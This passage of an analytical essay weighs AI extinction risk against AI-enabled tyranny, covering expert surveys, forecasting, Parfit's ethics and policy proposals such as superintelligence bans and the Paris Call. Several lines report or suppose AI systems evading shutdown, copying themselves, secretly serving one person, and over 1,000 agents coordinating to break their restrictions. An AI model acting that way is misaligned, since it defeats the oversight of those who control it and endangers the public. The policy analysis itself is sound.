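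The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the exercise and the worried group 31. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

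In this study, the institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. It left out permanent dystopia because it could not find a definition precise enough to forecast. A dictatorship that never ends would therefore not have counted, which is a serious omission for anyone comparing the two dangers.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore saw a substantial risk of harm from AI, but doubted that it would destroy humanity within 77 years. Much of their 30 per cent may be for outcomes that people would survive.

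An article quoted by Ethical Psychology argues that the two sides can't have disagreed because they had different information, since a lot of new information barely changed their views. The institute's researchers traced part of the disagreement to the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing that a world that usually changes slowly was about to end. The worried group thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show it wasn't.

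Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar division. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, but 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only 21 per cent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that not knowing the arguments affects how people judge the risk. It might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read the arguments.

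### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024 their team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and 3,718 answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent the effect on jobs.

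*Nature* reported the finding in April 2026. A few days later, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) made a different claim, which is false. People can worry about a risk without ranking it first, just as most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their biggest worry about the house when the roof leaks.

The AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues found concern about both misinformation and extinction in the same group of researchers. Of the respondents asked about particular dangers, 86 per cent thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the whole sample, 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. A researcher can believe that misinformation is nearly certain and extinction 5 per cent likely, and name misinformation when allowed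 only one answer.

Still, the 3 per cent figure casts doubt on the 5 per cent. Someone who really believed there was a one-in-twenty chance that everyone they know will be killed would probably mention it first. Perhaps the researchers were thinking of a distant future, since the main AI Impacts question had no deadline. Or perhaps many wrote "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

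Few answers in the London survey raised political dangers either. Concentration of power came up in 3.9 per cent and inequality in 3.8 per cent, only slightly more than the 3 per cent that mentioned existential risk. Another 4.0 per cent concerned alignment and control, which is why Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the 3 per cent figure "doesn’t tell the full story". O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a term they take from Narayanan and Kapoor. The worries researchers listed fit that conclusion, but 51 per cent of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI as capable as people across the board, is inevitable.

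### Who answers

About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, and fewer than 8 per cent completed the London survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation from AI Impacts. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys tend to attract people with less email to answer and people "keen to have their voices heard".

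AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation. Only about 10 per cent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists did not dominate the survey. However, the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, and participants who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates.

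Estimates from self-selected audiences can vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the speakers began, their median answer was already around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

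The age of these surveys may matter too, because most of them predate the break-ins and the mathematical proofs of 2026. In 2023, 35 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys' questions are too different to measure the change, but opinion seems to have moved towards caution.

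### Forecasts without a track record

If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and we don't know whether that skill extends to forecasts that run to 2100.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For AI, that rate depends on what counts as similar. No invention has wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who compares AI with electricity will start close to zero. One who compares it with the arrival of modern humans, after which the Neanderthals died out, will start much higher. Most of the disagreement comes from this choice of comparison, which statistics cannot settle.

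Some shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 the AI Impacts researchers expected about 27 years to pass before AI was likely to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI's unreleased model solved one of those, the Navier-Stokes problem, within three years. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the test results that AI systems later achieved.

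These mistakes are a good reason to distrust any low estimate of extinction risk that assumed slow progress. They don't show that the high estimates were right, because an AI system can get better at mathematics without getting any closer to killing people. Superforecasters now expect faster progress too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. Any superforecaster who still thinks extinction very unlikely needs a reason other than slow progress.

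### What a 10 per cent estimate can justify

An estimate of 10 per cent means little without a time period. Spread evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100, a 10 per cent risk comes to about 1.4 per cent a decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years therefore implies at least seven times as much risk over the next decade as a 10 per cent risk spread evenly to 2100.

Even with a deadline, an estimate of 10 per cent reflects how worried someone is, and a sensible person might have said 3 or 20. It can still support a decision that would be right across that range, or even at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Suppose that inspecting AI laboratories would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but add a 0.01 per cent risk of some equally bad outcome. The inspections would remove 1 percentage point of risk if extinction is 10 per cent likely, and 0.038 points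 if it is 0.38 per cent likely. Both are more than the 0.01 points they would add.

A worldwide ban might halve the risk of extinction but need such powerful enforcement that it created a 1 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, assumed here to be as bad as extinction. If the extinction risk is 10 per cent, the ban removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 1. If the extinction risk is 0.38 per cent, the ban removes 0.19 points and still adds 1, so it does more harm than good. The ban breaks even at an extinction risk of 2 per cent, which lies between the superforecasters' median estimate and the AI experts'. Existing surveys can't show whether the true risk is above or below 2 per cent.

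## Whether the difference matters for values and for policy

To decide whether a worldwide ban on superintelligence is worth some risk of tyranny, people need to judge how bad extinction would be compared with tyranny. They can't get that judgment from a survey of experts. Two people who agree on every probability can still want different policies if one cares mainly about people alive now and the other about everyone who might ever live.

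### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that destroying humanity would be "much worse than most people think".

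His reason was that much of human history may still be to come. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. If 1 per cent of people survived a war, their descendants might rebuild and live through nearly all of that future, whereas all of it would be lost if nobody survived.

This argument assumes that the lives of people who don't yet exist matter a great deal, and that the survivors could recover. If the survivors never recovered, the war that killed 99 per cent would destroy almost as much of the future as the war that killed everyone.

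Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about public opinion. They changed his 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable, and wrote "catastrophe" instead of "nuclear war". Participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers randomly assigned some participants a different version of the question. The table shows how many chose the difference between killing 80 per cent and killing everyone.

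| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

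Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. The researchers think people who are asked the question without a reminder focus on the victims and neglect the long term, which would explain why the reminder changed so many answers. But the reminder mentioned only the long term. A paragraph about the victims' suffering might have moved people the other way, so the results don't show that people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder.

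The last version described a future without war, crime or sadness, which nobody can promise. No version in the table described survivors living under a permanent dictatorship, the comparison that matters most for AI. Still, the jump from 50 to 77 per cent among British adults suggests that people care about how good the future would be as well as whether there is one.

People may not need to agree with Parfit to want extinction prevented. Schubert and colleagues asked a separate sample of 183 Americans how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and the average answer was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

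### Eighty million lives, counted two ways

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, expected deaths. A 10 per cent chance of a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity means 0.1 × 0.1 × 8 billion, which is also 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths among people alive today should therefore work equally hard to prevent either. Any reason to give one more weight has to come from the future generations at stake and from what survivors could rebuild.

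Suppose another 800 billion people will live if humanity survives. The 1 per cent chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 8 billion future lives, a hundred times the expected deaths among the living. The expected loss from the collapse is far smaller if the survivors recover. But if one such collapse in ten permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the 10 per cent chance of collapse would also carry a 1 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of losing the future. Someone who accepts Parfit's reasoning therefore needs a view on Kasirzadeh's question of whether a weakened society could recover.

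A bloodless, permanent dictatorship would add no deaths to the first calculation. Almost everyone would still consider it harmful, so the comparison has to include more than deaths.

### Duties to the living

Many people deny that possible future lives create duties for us now. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a third child whom a parent could have had but did not. Most of us would say that the parent wronged nobody, even if the child would have been happy. If nobody owes it to one possible child to create them, it is hard to see why anyone would owe it to 800 billion possible people.

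People disagree about whether preventing a future person's birth is a loss comparable to a death. Even if it isn't, extinction would be unacceptable because it would kill 8 billion people who want to go on living. It would also still be wrong to harm people who will exist whatever we do, for example by burying radioactive waste so carelessly that it injures someone born in 500 years.

Others put justice first. They hold that people whom AI has already harmed have a claim on whoever harmed them, and that a government can't set that claim aside because more people might benefit later. Schubert and colleagues write that if extinction is uniquely bad, people should be prepared to make "substantial sacrifices" for humanity's potential. People who put justice first will ask who would make those sacrifices. A government that weighed 800 billion future lives against the rights of a few million citizens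 could justify almost anything, including censorship and imprisonment without trial.

People can care about human survival without adding up the value of future lives. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts philosophers who want there to be more flourishing lives with those who think humanity is worth conserving because it already exists and is valuable. People can feel the same way about a language or a parliament, so someone who wants to conserve humanity might also want to conserve democratic government.

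These disagreements matter less the higher the risk of extinction, and estimates of that risk are disputed. A 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would justify an enormous effort even if future generations counted for nothing. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two or three days. At that level of risk, the case for putting extinction first rests almost entirely on future lives.

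### Rules that both sides could want

Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears dictatorship can support many of the same rules for different reasons. Independent testers could check whether a system evades shutdown and whether its developer has secretly trained it to serve one person. The secret training would be harder to detect, but both checks would require much the same access to the model.

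A duty to report incidents would help too. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and worked together to break its restrictions. Prompt reports would warn other companies what to look for and give legislators information that a company might prefer to keep to itself.

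Employees are likely to be the first to learn that a model is out of control, or that an executive has ordered that a model be made secretly loyal to them. Legal protection for whistleblowers is useful in both cases.

Limits on secret use of the strongest AI systems also help protect both the species and the political order. Exclusive access to such systems is one way a group could stage a coup, and a misaligned system inside a company could do great damage before outsiders knew it existed. A regulator could require companies to declare their most capable internal models and keep inspectable records of who uses them and for what.

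These rules mostly provide information. When a test finds something alarming, someone has to decide who may keep using the model, and the two groups may want opposite things.

### A few guarded hands, or many

Some AI companies publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes this for the most powerful models but would allow it for less capable ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and whoever downloaded it can remove the safeguards.

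The case for releasing model weights widely is partly political. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights let more companies compete, let people in poorer countries adapt AI to their needs, and give groups outside the leading laboratories some influence over how society governs it. The framework would weigh these benefits against the added risk in each case, and doesn't recommend releasing every model.

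Restricting powerful AI to a few well-guarded groups may therefore make catastrophe less likely and tyranny more likely, while wide release may do the reverse. Suppose the risk of tyranny over the next decade is 10 per cent if three groups have the strongest AI and 1 per cent if fifty do. The table adds this to the risk that at least one group causes a catastrophe, assuming that the groups act independently and that tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad and never happen together.

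| Chance that any one group causes a catastrophe | Total risk with three groups | Total risk with fifty groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% + 10% = 13.0% | 39.5% + 1% = 40.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% + 10% = 10.3% | 4.9% + 1% = 5.9% |

Restriction is much safer if each group has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but wide release is safer if the chance is 0.1 per cent. People with identical values could therefore disagree about which is safer because they estimate this chance differently. That is why people who expect misalignment tend to want fewer groups to have the technology, while people who expect AI to obey its users tend to want more groups to have it.

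A company can still release a model it has withheld, but it can't recall one that people have already copied. That is a reason to wait when nobody knows the risk, though a weaker one if the company could use the delay to gain a lead that nobody can overcome.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can hold the owners to account and challenge their decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a "federalist" compromise that borrows from constitutions. Central bodies with the power to demand evidence would enforce basic safeguards, while public, private and open-source developers competed. Governments would also build their own AI systems so that they and their citizens didn't depend entirely on companies. This sounds sensible for today's models, but it doesn't settle the hardest choice, which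 is whether a model that could help kill millions belongs among the competing systems or under central control.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, identifies how much central control there should be as the main disagreement over openness. It also reports that technical solutions are still missing. One useful solution would be a way to publish models with safeguards that are very hard to remove, which would reduce the danger of wide release without giving anyone a monopoly.

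### Surveillance or resilience

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom explains why much stronger central control might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, partly because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would eventually have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

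Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce something like this, and that civilisation will then almost certainly be devastated unless states become far better at stopping small groups and at cooperating. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

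If one person could kill millions, governments might have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines a system in which people wear tags that transmit video and sound, AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But it would take years to build, so governments that waited for an obvious threat might start too late.

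Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use universal surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never lose power. By his 2002 definition, an unbreakable global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, whereas the death of 15 per cent of humanity would not be if the survivors recovered. Universal surveillance could therefore risk a permanent disaster in order to prevent a recoverable one. That might still be worthwhile if disasters would otherwise keep happening until civilisation collapsed, but Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

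He also suggests narrower controls, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. A similar policy for AI would monitor large data centres instead of private homes. It would work only as long as dangerous systems needed large data centres, but it would do much less harm to freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In their later essay for the institute, they call efforts to stop AI from spreading "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint, so one theft or foreign release could defeat them. Resilience instead spreads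 the defences across society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

They also object to extraordinary measures on principle. According to Downes, who disagrees with them, they complain that such measures respond to harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. The concern about bypassing government is a good reason to have a legislature vote on any ban. But a fixed rule that governments must wait for demonstrated harm would rule out too much, because nobody can demonstrate extinction in time to prevent it.

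Britain is already doing some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, the government ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office said in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. A planned law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

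Better defences would be useful whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped model, and they wouldn't give any single group new power over everyone else. But resilience depends on society surviving the first attack, so it can't replace efforts to prevent a superintelligence that nobody could stop or a coup that disabled the courts and police in one night.

### Four proposals

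In a statement published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The first condition addresses the fear of losing control, and the second addresses the fear that a few companies will decide everyone's future.

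The call for a prohibition drew signatories from both sides of the debate. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who fear extinction, alongside Acemoglu and Harari, who have written mostly about institutions. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, also signed. The institute listed concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction. People can evidently worry about several of these at once, as the Zurich experiments on distraction also suggested. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people endorsed the call.

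The institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since someone can oppose unregulated development and still want their country to win a regulated race. The call does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, and enforcement is where the danger of concentrated power would arise.

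Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a new cabinet-level agency. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many fields, or that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill therefore covers a system that could carry out a coup even if it couldn't match people across many fields.

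The definition is also much broader than the usual one, which requires AI to be far better than the best humans. Some of today's models might meet it, depending on how the agency interpreted "match" and "across a broad range". The agency would approve advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Banning the technology for everyone avoids a government monopoly on superintelligence. However, the summary has no specific provision for the armed forces, whose secret projects would be hardest for a civilian agency to inspect. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

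Both sides could want most of the rules in the Paris Call of November 2026. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies support independent evaluation, shared warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories want to address the removal of safeguards from open-weight models while preserving the benefits of openness, but they don't say where to set the limit.

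The Paris Call discusses misuse and loss of control but never mentions the concentration of power. Its rules could still make a coup harder to hide. But they are weak because developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and neither the United States nor China signed. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

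Britain wants to go further through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, informing governments and the public about risks, having independent experts check developers, and keeping AI from bad actors. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That could produce common rules for rival countries, but it might also leave British companies without binding AI rules for years.

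The compact's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". An AI-backed dictator could fully comply with that principle, because he is human. Burnham also said that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public", which would exclude the dictator. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers are unlikely to sign a promise about elected governments. Britain may therefore get agreement on human control much more easily than on which humans should have it.
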